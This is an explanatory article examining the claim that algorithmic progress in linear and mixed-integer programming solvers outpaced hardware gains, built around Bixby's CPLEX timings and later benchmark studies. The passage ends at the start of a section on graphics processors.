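# Grötschel's linear-programming speedup: do algorithms outpace Moore's law?

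## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Grötschel's linear-programming speedup is a comparison of how long computers needed to solve the same production-planning problem in 1988 and in 2003. The calculation would have taken 82 years with the machines and software of 1988, but it took about one minute in 2003, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms (the step-by-step procedures a program follows) contributed a factor of about 43,000. The comparison is named after the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, who supplied it to a panel advising the US President, but the timings came from Robert Bixby, co-founder of the company that made the software.

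The claim became widely known through a sidebar on page 71 of *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers appointed by the President to advise the White House. Grötschel was then a professor at the Technische Universität Berlin and vice president of the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB), a research centre for applied mathematics and computing. His honours, according to ZIB, include the Dantzig Prize and the John von Neumann Theory Prize, both for his work on optimisation.

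### What the sidebar was for

The report reviewed the programme through which fourteen federal agencies coordinate their unclassified computing research, and PCAST wanted more money for that research. The agencies reported spending over $4 billion a year, but the council found that much of this paid for computing infrastructure in other fields. Experts reviewed the 100 largest awards that the National Institutes of Health had counted toward the total, worth nearly $600 million, and judged that only 2% to 11% of the money went to computing research. The council called for at least $1 billion a year for new and potentially transformative work. It argued that companies would not fill the gap because they spend most of their research budgets on developing products. Lazowska, Graham and Shaw (2011), three members of the working group behind the report, made the case again in an essay also titled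 *Designing a Digital Future*.

The sidebar appears in the report's pages on supercomputers, where PCAST warned against letting purchases of current machines "crowd out" basic research. An example of algorithms doing more than processors suited that argument well. The history of the software supports it less clearly. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, recalled looking for research funding in 1987 and 1988 with "zero success" and then founding CPLEX as a business. But Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, credited a theoretical paper of 1984 with reviving the whole subject, which fits the council's argument better.

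The sidebar's number concerns one planning problem, while its thesis is that "in many areas" the gains from algorithms have "vastly exceeded" the gains from processor speed, so the two need different evidence. PCAST mentioned speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning as fields whose algorithms had improved greatly in a decade, but conceded that this improvement is hard to quantify because it is as much a matter of quality as of running time. An old speech recogniser given a thousand times longer to run would still make most of the same mistakes. A planning problem of Grötschel's kind has one best value, which old and new software should both reach, so they can be compared by running time alone. Progress in optimisation is therefore unusually easy to measure, and optimisation is the only field for which PCAST supported its thesis with figures. These were the 43,000 and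 a factor of about 30,000 for a harder class of problems, both from Grötschel.

In March 2011 the *New York Times* reported on the claim. Ed Lazowska, who had co-chaired the working group, told the newspaper that ingenuity in algorithms had produced improvements that "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial", according to UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), a notice from his department at the University of Washington. That sentence does not include the restriction to "many areas".

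### Linear programs

A linear program (LP) is a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity, meaning a weighted sum of the unknowns, subject to linear limits. "Program" here means an optimisation problem, not software.

Take a small factory that builds pumps and compressors. A pump brings in $5,000 of profit and uses 6 days of labour and 1 tonne of steel. A compressor brings in $4,000 and uses 4 days of labour and 2 tonnes of steel. Each month the factory has 24 days of labour and 6 tonnes of steel. With x pumps and y compressors, and profit in thousands of dollars, the problem is:

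- maximise 5x + 4y
- labour: 6x + 4y ≤ 24
- steel: x + 2y ≤ 6
- x and y at least 0

On a graph each limit is a straight line, and the plans that satisfy all the limits fill a four-sided region. Plans with equal profit lie on parallel straight lines. As such a line moves outwards, towards higher profit, the last part of the region it touches is a corner or a whole edge, which has corners at its ends. So checking the corners is enough to find the highest profit.

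| Pumps | Compressors | Profit ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 21 |
| 0 | 3 | 12 |

The best plan is 3 pumps and 1.5 compressors a month, the half being a machine that the factory finishes the month after.

A short proof shows that no plan can do better. Multiplying the labour limit by 0.75 and the steel limit by 0.5, then adding them, gives 5x + 4y ≤ 21, where the left side is the profit. The multipliers act as prices of $750 for a day of labour and $500 for a tonne of steel. Finding the best such prices is itself a linear program, called the "dual" of the original, and every LP has one.

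Checking every corner works for two products but soon becomes impractical as products and limits are added. With 50 products and 50 limits, a corner is a point where 50 of the 100 boundaries meet, and there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50. Software for these problems, called a solver, therefore has to find the best corner without checking them all.

### How solvers find the answer

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. In the factory, it might start at zero production, move to 4 pumps (profit 20), then to 3 pumps and 1.5 compressors (profit 21). The only other neighbour is worse, so it stops. Stopping is safe because the region has flat sides and no dents, so a corner that beats its neighbours beats every other corner. *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Bixby and Rothberg,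 2003) shows the method in three dimensions, where it visits four of the eight corners as the value rises from 0 through 21 and 23 to the best value, 28.

Even so, each step takes a lot of arithmetic. An early test was to find the cheapest diet that would meet a person's nutritional needs, choosing from 77 foods. The calculation took 120 person-days on desk calculators in 1947, according to Borndörfer and Grötschel's course *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* (2012). The resulting diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the one the economist George Stigler had found by educated guesswork.

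The walk just described is the primal simplex method. The dual simplex method, from 1954, applies the same procedure to the dual problem, the one about prices. It keeps the prices valid at every step and repairs the corresponding production plan, which may break some of the limits, until it breaks none. Both methods reach the same optimum, but on a given problem one may need far fewer steps than the other, or less computation per step.

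A barrier method, or interior-point method, stays away from the boundary until the end. It adds to the objective a penalty that grows without limit as a plan approaches any boundary, usually by way of logarithms. In the factory it would maximise

5x + 4y + μ · [log x + log y + log(24 − 6x − 4y) + log(6 − x − 2y)]

for some positive number μ. When μ is large, the best point lies well inside the region. The method then shrinks μ step by step, and the best point drifts towards the true optimum. Narendra Karmarkar's paper of 1984 set off the work that made such methods practical. Commercial solvers normally add a final stage, "crossover", that moves from the barrier method's answer to an exact corner.

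The first CPLEX of 1988 relied on primal simplex, but by the 1990s a solver could offer three competitive methods. The gains from "better algorithms" in the sidebar can come partly from switching to another method and partly from carrying out an old one more efficiently, for instance by skipping the zeros that make up most of the data in a large problem.

### Whole numbers

Suppose the factory cannot leave a compressor half built. The problem is then a mixed-integer program (MIP), an LP in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. Rounding the LP solution works poorly. Rounding up to 3 pumps and 2 compressors requires 26 days of labour, more than are available, and rounding down to 3 pumps and 1 compressor gives a profit of only 19. The best whole-number plan is 4 pumps and no compressors, for a profit of 20.

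The standard way to find it is branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets 21, with 1.5 compressors. It then splits the problem in two:

- With at least 2 compressors, the best plan earns 18 and happens to be whole.
- With at most 1 compressor, the best plan earns 20.67 but has 3⅓ pumps, so the solver splits again. At most 3 pumps gives 19, and at least 4 pumps gives 20.

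Solving this problem, which has only two unknowns, took five linear programs. In a large model the number of branches can grow enormously, so it is important to discard them early. The solver can discard a branch whenever its LP value is no better than that of a whole-number plan it has already found. Faster LP methods speed up every branch, but better pruning can remove millions of branches at once, so MIPs leave more room for algorithmic gains than LPs do.

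### Splitting a speedup

To divide a total speedup between software and hardware, one needs a third running time besides the first and the last: the old software on the new machine. Call the old software's time on the old machine A, its time on the new machine B, and the new software's time on the new machine C. Then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

where A/B is the hardware speedup and B/C the algorithmic speedup. The sidebar's figures imply a B of about 43,000 minutes, or 30 days. If the newer software had gained equally from the faster machine, it would have needed about 17 hours on the 1988 hardware.

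| | 1988 machine | 2003 machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 software | 82 years | about 30 days (implied) |
| 2003 software | about 17 hours (implied) | about 1 minute |

The hardware and algorithmic factors multiply, so powers of ten give a fairer measure of each one's share of the 43-million-fold speedup than ordinary division does. Hardware contributed 3 powers of ten and algorithms about 4.6, so algorithms supplied about three-fifths of the gain on this scale.

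The two implied entries in the table correspond to the teams in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), an experiment on software that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. One team ran new solvers on 20-year-old hardware, and the other ran 20-year-old solvers on new hardware. This design makes the comparison easy to picture, but separating hardware from software is still awkward because programmers write new software for new machines.

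Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. Old 32-bit programs leave much of a modern chip idle, and new programs will not run on the old computers. To estimate the hardware speedup, they ran one old version of CPLEX on 33 linear programs, using a Pentium III and a processor almost two decades newer. The newer processor was 21 times as fast on average, but the speedup on individual problems ranged from 16 to nearly 47 times. In a second test, filling the new machine with other work halved its speed. A single hardware factor is therefore an average over problems and conditions, and the factor for one problem could differ substantially from it.

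The choice of old machine matters even more. Grötschel's 2004 lecture *OR on OR* included a table of machine speedups taken from Bixby. A 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 was 800 times faster than a Sun 3/50, a 1980s workstation, but a Compaq server from about 2000 was only 10 times faster than a Cray X-MP supercomputer. The sidebar's factor of 1,000 is in line with the desktop comparisons. An organisation that owned a Cray in 1988 would have gained much less from newer hardware, and its solve time in 1988 would have been much shorter than 82 years.

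### Transistors and processor speed

PCAST described Moore's law as a prediction that the density of transistors on a chip will keep doubling every one to two years. This is not directly a prediction about speed because, as the council noted, turning more transistors into a faster computer takes new circuit designs, processor architectures and system software. In 2012, Bixby wrote that individual processors were making relatively little progress and that most new computing power came from putting more cores, or separate processing units, on each chip. Barrier methods can spread their work over many cores, but simplex methods had hardly managed to do so, and a denser chip could therefore leave them about as slow as before.

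The sidebar's heading, "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law", thus refers to transistor density, but the figures under it compare algorithms with processor speed. The 1,000-fold gain in processor speed is equivalent to a doubling every 18 months, and the 43,000-fold gain from algorithms to a doubling slightly faster than once a year. Over the same fifteen years, transistor density would have grown about 180-fold if it doubled every two years and about 33,000-fold if it doubled every year. The gain from algorithms is more than 200 times the first figure but only about 30% larger than the second.

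## The test behind the number

The 43,000 comes from a run that Robert Bixby started in Houston on 13 November 2002. He gave CPLEX 1.0, the release of 1988, a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, on a PC with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor. The slides that Bixby and Rothberg presented in September 2003 track the run by date and city, apparently following Bixby's travels. It had been going for 8 days when he was in Berlin, 15 at Dagstuhl, 19 in Amsterdam and 23 when he was back in Houston. The answer came after 29.8 days, in mid-December. Later releases needed far less time for the same model on the same machine:

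| Software | Running time | Speedup over CPLEX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | about 480 |
| CPLEX 8.0 (2002) | 86.7 seconds | about 29,700 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | about 43,500 |

The 2003 slides date the last timing to February but give no version number. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, attributed it to CPLEX 9.0, so he had probably timed a version still in development.

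The pace hardly changed over the fifteen years. The software's speed on this model doubled every 12 months between 1988 and 1997 and every 11 months between 1997 and 2003.

### From 30 days to 82 years

The sidebar's other figures follow from this run and a round factor of 1,000. Dividing 29.8 days by 59.1 seconds gives 43,565, which PCAST's report gives as "roughly 43,000". Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 29,800 days, or 81.6 years, which the report rounds to 82. There are 43.1 million minutes in 82 years, which matches the total speedup of 43 million.

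The 82 years must be an extrapolation, since a run started in 1988 would not finish until 2070. Someone very likely multiplied Bixby's 29.8 days by an assumed hardware factor of 1,000, which gives about 81.6 years. This is an inference, because the calculation does not appear in the lectures where one might expect it.

Grötschel regularly used Bixby's figures and credited him for them. In his Berlin lecture of October 2014, he thanked Bixby for information and slides. In a Tokyo talk the same month, *Future perspectives of optimization*, Grötschel (2014) marked the speedup figures "Courtesy Bob Bixby". Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, again took solver speedups from Bixby, this time from a talk given ten days earlier. But the Berlin lecture used Bixby's averages over many problems, and neither it nor the 2024 lecture mentions the production-planning run or the 82 years. The number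 probably reached PCAST from Bixby through Grötschel, but it is unknown who did the multiplication.

### The factor of 1,000

Bixby measured the algorithmic factor, but the hardware factor of 1,000 is an estimate with several possible sources. The 2003 slides use his factor of 800 for the speedup from a Sun 3/50 to a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Scaling that by clock speed to the 2.0 GHz test machine gives about 940. The popular version of Moore's law, doubling every 18 months, gives 1,024 over 15 years. Bixby had also described the hardware gain since the late 1980s as three orders of magnitude.

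A later version of the Bixby and Rothberg slides shows the same run beside a hardware factor of 1,600, so the 1,000 presumably did not come from there. The choice of hardware factor changes the headline considerably. A factor of 800 would have given 65 years and a total speedup of 35 million, and a factor of 1,600 would have given 131 years and 70 million. The 43,500 would be the same either way.

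The 82 years also depend on which old machine one assumes. Most of the machine speedups in Grötschel's 2004 lecture are for a Compaq server that was, by Bixby's estimates, about as fast as the test PC. Applied to the 29.8 days, they give:

| Older machine | Estimated hardware speedup | Implied time for CPLEX 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun 3/50 workstation | 900 | 73 years |
| PC with a 25 MHz Intel 386 | 400 | 33 years |
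| IBM 3090 mainframe | 45 | 3.7 years |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 10 | 10 months |

These times assume that the old machine had enough memory to hold the model, and most such machines did not. The slides do not give the model's number of non-zero coefficients, but three models in Bixby's test set with 1.5 to 1.7 million variables have 3.4 to 5.3 million non-zeros. At 12 bytes each (8 for the value and 4 for its position), the coefficients alone would take 40 to 64 megabytes. Five working numbers for each variable, such as its cost, its limits and its current value, would add another 63 megabytes. So the solver would have needed at least 100 megabytes, not counting memory for the large systems of equations it solves at every step.

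A Sun 3/50 had 4 megabytes of memory. The Cray in the table had 128, which might just have been enough. A workstation would have had to fetch data from disk at almost every step, if it could run the problem at all, and would have taken much longer than 82 years. The 82-year figure is therefore for an imaginary computer with a 1988 processor and the memory of a 2002 PC. The factor of 1,000 understates hardware's contribution, because larger memories made it possible to attempt a problem of this size.

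### What "algorithms" covers

Bixby's 2015 slide has the line "The algorithm: Dantzig's primal simplex algorithm!" under the timings. The line is missing from the 2003 slides and from Bixby's *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which repeats the timings. It is consistent with the first CPLEX's reliance on primal simplex. If the line applies to all the timings, the old and new software both used Dantzig's 1947 method, and the factor of 43,500 came from how programmers implemented it rather than from a switch to dual simplex or a barrier method.

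To see where 43,500 could come from, it helps to look at a single step of the method. At each corner the solver keeps a "basis", a set of variables that may take values other than zero while the rest stay fixed, usually at zero. The basis has one variable for each constraint, so 401,640 of them here. A step to a neighbouring corner swaps one variable:

1. Pricing: the solver picks a variable outside the basis whose increase would improve the objective.
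2. It solves a system of 401,640 equations to find how the basis variables change as the new one grows.
3. Ratio test: it finds which basis variable reaches its limit first. That one leaves.
4. It solves a second system of the same size, which it needs for updating the prices.
5. It updates all the values and starts again.

The running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Programmers can make the problem smaller before the first step, choose better steps, or make each step faster.

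**Presolve** makes the problem smaller. Suppose the pump factory from the earlier example also had a rule against building more than 10 pumps a month. Presolve would delete the rule, because the labour limit already stops production at 4. It also removes variables that the constraints force to a single value, and each removal can make others possible. The idea is older than CPLEX. In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002), Bixby cited a 1975 paper on it by Brearley, Mitra and Williams, and in his 2012 history he counted Whizard, a 1980 mainframe program, among the first to do it really well. The history gives no date for presolve in CPLEX's LP code. If CPLEX 1.0 lacked it, part of the 43,500-fold speedup came from catching up with software that already existed in 1988.

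**Pricing rules** affect the number of steps. When the factory makes nothing, an extra pump adds $5,000 and an extra compressor $4,000. Dantzig's original rule picks the product with the largest gain per unit, so it starts with pumps. But the choice depends on the units. If the factory counted compressors by the dozen, the gains would be $5,000 and $48,000, and the rule would start with compressors.

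The steepest-edge rule divides each gain by the distance the solution moves, counting changes in unused labour and steel as well as in output. With gains in thousands of dollars:

- pump: 5 / √(1² + 6² + 1²) ≈ 0.81
- compressor: 4 / √(1² + 4² + 2²) ≈ 0.87

So steepest edge starts with compressors, whether the factory counts them singly or by the dozen. Both rules reach the best plan in two steps here, but on large models steepest edge usually needs far fewer steps. Each step takes extra work, though, because the rule has to keep track of the distances. Devex pricing, which Paula Harris of British Petroleum published in 1974, saves much of that work by approximating the distances.

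Bixby's history lists steepest edge for the dual simplex method among the main advances of around 1990. In his Berlin lecture, Grötschel called the rule one key to why dual simplex surprisingly turned out to be faster than primal in the mid-nineties. Neither statement helps explain a run that used primal simplex. A better primal pricing rule may well have contributed, but the slides do not name the rules the two versions used.

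**Sparse linear algebra** reduces the computation in each step. A full table of the coefficients in one of those systems would have 161 billion entries. Almost all are zero, since the three comparable models average only two to three and a half non-zeros per variable. By the 1970s, LP programs already took advantage of the zeros by splitting the table into two triangular ones, which are easy to solve one equation at a time, and updating these after each swap instead of starting over.

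The later advance exploits zeros in the answer as well. Bringing in one variable may change only a few hundred of the 401,640 in the basis, yet a simple program checks every position to find them. In 1988 Gilbert and Peierls published a method that first traces which positions can be non-zero and then computes only those. Bixby's history cites their paper for the "vastly improved linear algebra" that simplex codes gained around 1990 on large, sparse models. If 400 positions out of 401,640 change, the method can make that part of the work up to 1,000 times faster. The saving would be small on a model with 1,000 constraints.

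Better linear algebra is therefore the most plausible large contributor to the 43,500-fold speedup. It speeds up both primal and dual simplex, dates from the right period, and helps most on models as big as this one. The slides can't confirm this, because they give only total running times. Dividing the gain among the three would require the number of steps in each run and the size of the model after presolve.

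### How good the test is

The test is a sound comparison of two programs. Bixby let the old one run for a month until it finished, rather than stopping it early and estimating the rest. Both programs ran on the same machine, so the factor of 43,500 does not depend on any guess about hardware. Bixby wrote in 2012 that primal simplex was by then rarely the fastest of the three methods, so a 2003 solver that was free to choose among them might have needed less than 59.1 seconds, which would have made the speedup larger.

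In Grötschel's 2013 lecture slides, the time needed to solve a model varies widely with the method. On one model with 1.1 million constraints, primal simplex took 31 seconds and dual simplex took 163, while the barrier method had not finished after 10,069. On another, with 2 million constraints, the barrier method took 1,938 seconds and primal simplex took 6,752, while dual simplex had not finished after 10,054. Because methods can differ this much on a single model, results from one model are a poor guide to solvers in general.

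Bixby, who picked the model, also had an interest in the result, because he worked for ILOG, the company that sold CPLEX. The slides give no reason for his choice, and a presenter who wants one example of progress has reason to pick an impressive one. According to Bixby's figures in Grötschel's 2004 lecture, the average speedup from CPLEX 1.0 to CPLEX 5.0 was a factor of 22, while the speedup on the production-planning model was a factor of 480.

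CPLEX 1.0 was probably not an unusually weak baseline. According to the same lecture, it was 4.7 times faster than XMP, a well-known code from 1979. But programs from the same period differed widely in speed. Bixby's history describes a 1986 comparison in which LINDO, a PC program, was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver. He estimated that the mainframe itself was about 15 times faster than the PC, which leaves a factor of about 11 between the two programs. A test that started from another vendor's 1988 software could have produced quite a different speedup.

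The biggest weakness is the size of the problem. The largest models in that 1986 comparison had about 1,000 constraints and 1,000 variables. Bixby's example of an "unsolvable" LP from the mid-1980s, an airline model, had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. The production-planning model has 91 times as many constraints and 236 times as many variables as the airline model. At this scale, inefficiencies that hardly mattered on 1988 problems, like going through every zero, could take up most of the running time. A planner in 1988 would have built a much smaller model, perhaps by grouping products together or planning by the month instead of the week, and CPLEX 1.0 would have had a fair chance of solving it.

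## Results over many problems and later years

Bixby also compared old and new versions of CPLEX over whole sets of linear programs, where one very large model has little effect on the result. The speedup from algorithms was still larger than the speedup from hardware, but by a factor of two or three instead of 43.

| | Algorithmic speedup | Hardware speedup | Algorithms' share, in powers of ten |
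|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 1988–2000 | 2,360 | 800 | 54% |
| Test set, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 52% |
| Sidebar's single model, 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 61% |

The figures for 2000 come from Grötschel's 2004 lecture, which credits Bixby, and those for 2004 come from Bixby's 2012 history. The history gives the second product as 3300 · 2000, but its total of 5,280,000 is 3,300 times 1,600.

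### The fastest of three methods

For each model, Bixby compared the primal simplex method of 1988 with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier in the later version. He conceded that this rule is debatable. It assumes that the user always picks the fastest method, although a computer with several cores can come close by running all three at once and stopping when one finishes.

The "unsolvable" airline model of the 1980s shows how much the choice can matter. Bixby gave these times for CPLEX 3.0, all on the same workstation:

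| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's pricing rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest edge | 273 |

Switching from primal simplex to the best method within the same software version made this model 100 times faster to solve. The average of 3,300 includes such gains, but the production-planning figure of 43,500 apparently does not. An average for primal simplex alone would probably be lower.

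Grötschel's lecture also includes lower estimates from Bixby: an average 22-fold gain up to CPLEX 5.0 and a further 3.7-fold gain up to version 7.1. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 81-fold, compared with 2,360-fold over nearly the same years. The slides do not explain the difference, but the most likely reasons are the fastest-of-three rule and a different choice of models.

### What an average hides

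Solver developers usually average speedups with a geometric mean. Suppose a new solver cuts the solving time for one model from 100 seconds to 1 and for another from 100 seconds to 25, which are speedups of 100 and 4. Their ordinary average is 52, but their geometric mean is √(100 × 4) = 20. The total time falls from 200 seconds to 26, a speedup of only 7.7.

The geometric mean treats gains and losses alike. If one model becomes 100 times faster and another 100 times slower, the geometric mean is 1, meaning no change, while the ordinary average is about 50. But the geometric mean doesn't show how much the speedup varies between models. From 1997 to 2001 the geometric mean speedup over 677 linear programs was 2.3, as Koch and colleagues noted in their review of earlier studies, while models with more than 500,000 constraints sped up more than 20-fold. The production-planning model, with about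 400,000 constraints, became 62 times faster between the CPLEX versions of 1997 and 2002. Its size probably explains much of why it sped up more than the average.

In his 2022 lecture, Bixby reported no significant algorithmic improvement in LP from 2004 until about 2015, and then a speedup of about 3 times for simplex methods on large models.

### The 30,000-fold figure for mixed-integer programs

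The sidebar's other figure, about 30,000 for mixed-integer programs, matches a test that Bixby ran in late 2007. He took twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991), the first that could handle MIPs, to 11.0 (2007), and ran them all on identical machines. His history gives the number of models as 1,892, and his later slides give 1,852. Each run had a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He then compared each version with the next:

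1. He kept the models that at least one of the two versions solved.
2. Where the other version failed, he entered 30,000 seconds as its time.
3. He took the geometric mean of the speedups.
4. He multiplied the eleven means together.

The result was a speedup of 29,530. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi, an optimisation researcher at the University of Bologna, compared version 1.2 directly with version 11.0 on 1,734 MIPs and got a geometric mean speedup of 67.9. The two results differ by a factor of more than 400, although both are for the same two versions and apparently much the same models.

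An invented example with two models and three versions shows how this can happen:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy model | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Hard model | unsolved | unsolved | 300 s |

From A to B, only the easy model counts, and the speedup is 100. From B to C, the speedup is 1 on the easy model and 30,000/300 = 100 on the hard one, so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives an overall speedup of 1,000, but comparing A directly with C gives 100 on each model, so the mean is 100.

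The chained figure is higher because chaining assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the hard model gained as much speed from version A to version B as the easy one did. Nobody could time the hard model on version A. The true mean speedup would be about 3,200 if version A needed a year to solve it, and about 110 if it needed ten hours.

Lodi's mean speedup of 67.9 has the opposite weakness, since it is close to a minimum. Within 30,000 seconds, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of 1,852 models and version 11.0 solved 67.1%. For about half of the models, the time limit is therefore used in place of the old running time, which could have been far longer. Models that neither version solved would count as a speedup of 1. If Lodi's 1,734 models came from the same 1,852, they included at least 490 that version 11.0 could not solve. Dropping those, as Bixby did, would raise the mean to about 360. Chaining would account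 for most of the remaining factor of 80 between that mean and 29,530, which is an extrapolation.

Bixby later extended his calculation to Gurobi, a solver from a new company he had co-founded. In 2009 it performed about as well as CPLEX 11.0, so he multiplied its gains by the earlier ones. His estimate of the speedup from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 fell from a factor of 16.2 in his 2012 history to 12.8 in his 2015 slides and 9.3 in his 2017 slides, probably because the company's collection of test models had changed. The combined speedup since 1991 still reached a factor of 1.3 million in 2017.

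Other totals are just as hard to interpret. In *MIPLIB 2010*, a paper on a public library of test problems, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues put the algorithmic speedup at a factor of 55,000 and the total with hardware at something like 100 million over 20 years. They also warned that developers tend to tune solvers to models already known to be solvable. In a 2019 talk, *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University, who runs the best-known public solver benchmarks, put the historic speedup at a factor of one trillion.

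### The jump of 1998

The largest step in Bixby's chain, a factor of more than 10, came with CPLEX 6.5 in 1998. For about thirty years, researchers had published ideas for solving MIPs, and commercial solvers had used almost none of them. Bixby's team set out to include as many as possible.

Cutting planes were among the most important. A cutting plane is an extra limit that removes fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. In the pump factory, multiplying the labour limit by 1/8 and the steel limit by 1/4 and adding them gives

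x + y ≤ 4.5

The factory can only build whole machines, so x + y must be a whole number and cannot exceed 4. Adding the limit x + y ≤ 4 rules out the fractional plan of 3 pumps and 1.5 compressors. The best plan for the new linear program is 4 pumps and no compressors, which is already whole. With this one cut, the solver doesn't need to branch and solves two linear programs instead of five.

Ralph Gomory published general methods for generating such cuts between 1958 and 1960. Bixby and Rothberg later switched off one kind of cut at a time and found that removing Gomory's mixed-integer cuts slowed the solver most, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Much of the speedup measured for 1998 therefore came from mathematics up to forty years old. The second-largest step, a factor of nearly 5.5 in 1994, came from a mature dual simplex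 method, which solved the linear programs inside each MIP faster.

### From 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers directly, without chaining, by running versions from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern PC. For each problem, they took the best time from any old solver (CPLEX, Xpress or, for LP only, MOSEK) and the best from any new one (the same three, plus Gurobi and, for LP only, COPT). This measures what a user with access to every product could achieve.

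Both generations solved 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 MIPs within 24 hours. On these, the average speedups were:

| | Algorithms | Hardware | Total | Algorithms' share, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 9 | 20 | 180 | 42% |
| MIP | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 57% |

The hardware factor is based partly on CPLEX's simplex code for network problems, which had hardly changed in twenty years. On 16 such problems, the old version averaged 1,146 seconds on a Pentium III and 56 seconds on the new PC, according to slides by Koch and colleagues. The new version also averaged 56 seconds on the new PC, so this speedup of about 20 times did not come from better algorithms.

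Two features of the test favour algorithms. The new solvers could use all eight cores of the PC, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the benefit of newer hardware is counted as algorithmic progress. Vendors had also tuned their recent versions on the public MIP libraries that supplied the test problems.

For LP, hardware contributed more than algorithms between 2001 and 2020, the reverse of the order in the sidebar's heading. Progress in both had slowed sharply. The 3,300-fold gain from algorithms in 1988–2004 amounts to 66% a year, and the 9-fold gain in 2001–2020 to about 12%. The hardware rate fell from 59% a year to 16%. If transistor density had doubled every two years, it would have grown about 1,000-fold in twenty years, far more than the 9-fold gain from algorithms.

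### How scoring changes the result

The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations could solve. To include the rest, one has to assign a time to every failure. Some benchmarks enter the time limit, and others multiply it by 10 or 100 as a penalty. Koch and colleagues calculated what this would do to the speedup on one set of 240 MIPs:

| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
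|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers and problems are the same throughout. Allowing more time or adding a penalty would produce a larger number.

Speedups vary even more between individual problems. The next table gives total speedups from an old solver on the Pentium III to a new solver on the new PC. A node is one branch of the branch-and-bound search.

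| Problem | Old time | New time | Old nodes | New nodes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 s | 1.62 s | 131 | 24 | 33 |
| air05 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 1,961 | 2,189 | 209 |
| cap6000 | 268 s | 0.10 s | 16,768 | 1 | 2,680 |
| neos-1171737 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 28,354 | 1 | 43,725 |

The largest gains came where the new solver hardly needed to branch at all.

Choosing problems that were slow on the old version also raises the average speedup. Between CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 the mean speedup over 758 MIPs was about 12, but it was 528 on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Part of this difference is probably due to chance. Reordering the constraints of a MIP can greatly change its running time, so the slow problems include some that the old solver happened to run slowly. A new solver would do better on those even without any real improvement.

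### Problems that became solvable

A ratio also leaves out any problem that has no old running time. In the scoring example, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 MIPs within a day on the modern PC. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these 149 problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives a speedup of about 830, but Koch and colleagues called such a figure misleading because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

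Faster hardware alone would have done little for these problems. Of the 339 MIPs, the old solvers finished only 14 between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have solved only 14 more within two hours. This is the best evidence that algorithms mattered more than hardware for MIPs, and the factor of 50 does not include this evidence.

The argument is weaker for LP because, with few exceptions, the old codes can solve today's linear programs if they have enough time and memory. The biggest change was in the size of problem that fits into a computer, and much of that increase came from 64-bit processors, which can address more than 4 gigabytes of memory. One model published in 2008 had 29 million variables and 20 million constraints, and no solver could handle it at the time. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days. About a decade later modern codes on a large server took 16.5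 hours, which is about 200 times faster, but that speedup reflects both new software and a much bigger machine.

MIP solvers have continued to improve since 2020. According to the 2025 review *Last fifty years of integer linear programming*, solvers can now find optimal solutions in seconds for problems that were out of reach a decade earlier. FICO, which sells Xpress, advertises MIP solving up to 5.7 times faster than in 2020. Its comparison of two recent versions a year apart shows a smaller gain of 14% overall and 24% on models that take at least 100 seconds.

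### Linear programs on graphics processors

In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Simplex and barrier methods solve large, sparse systems of equations at every step, and this work is hard to split into so many parallel pieces.

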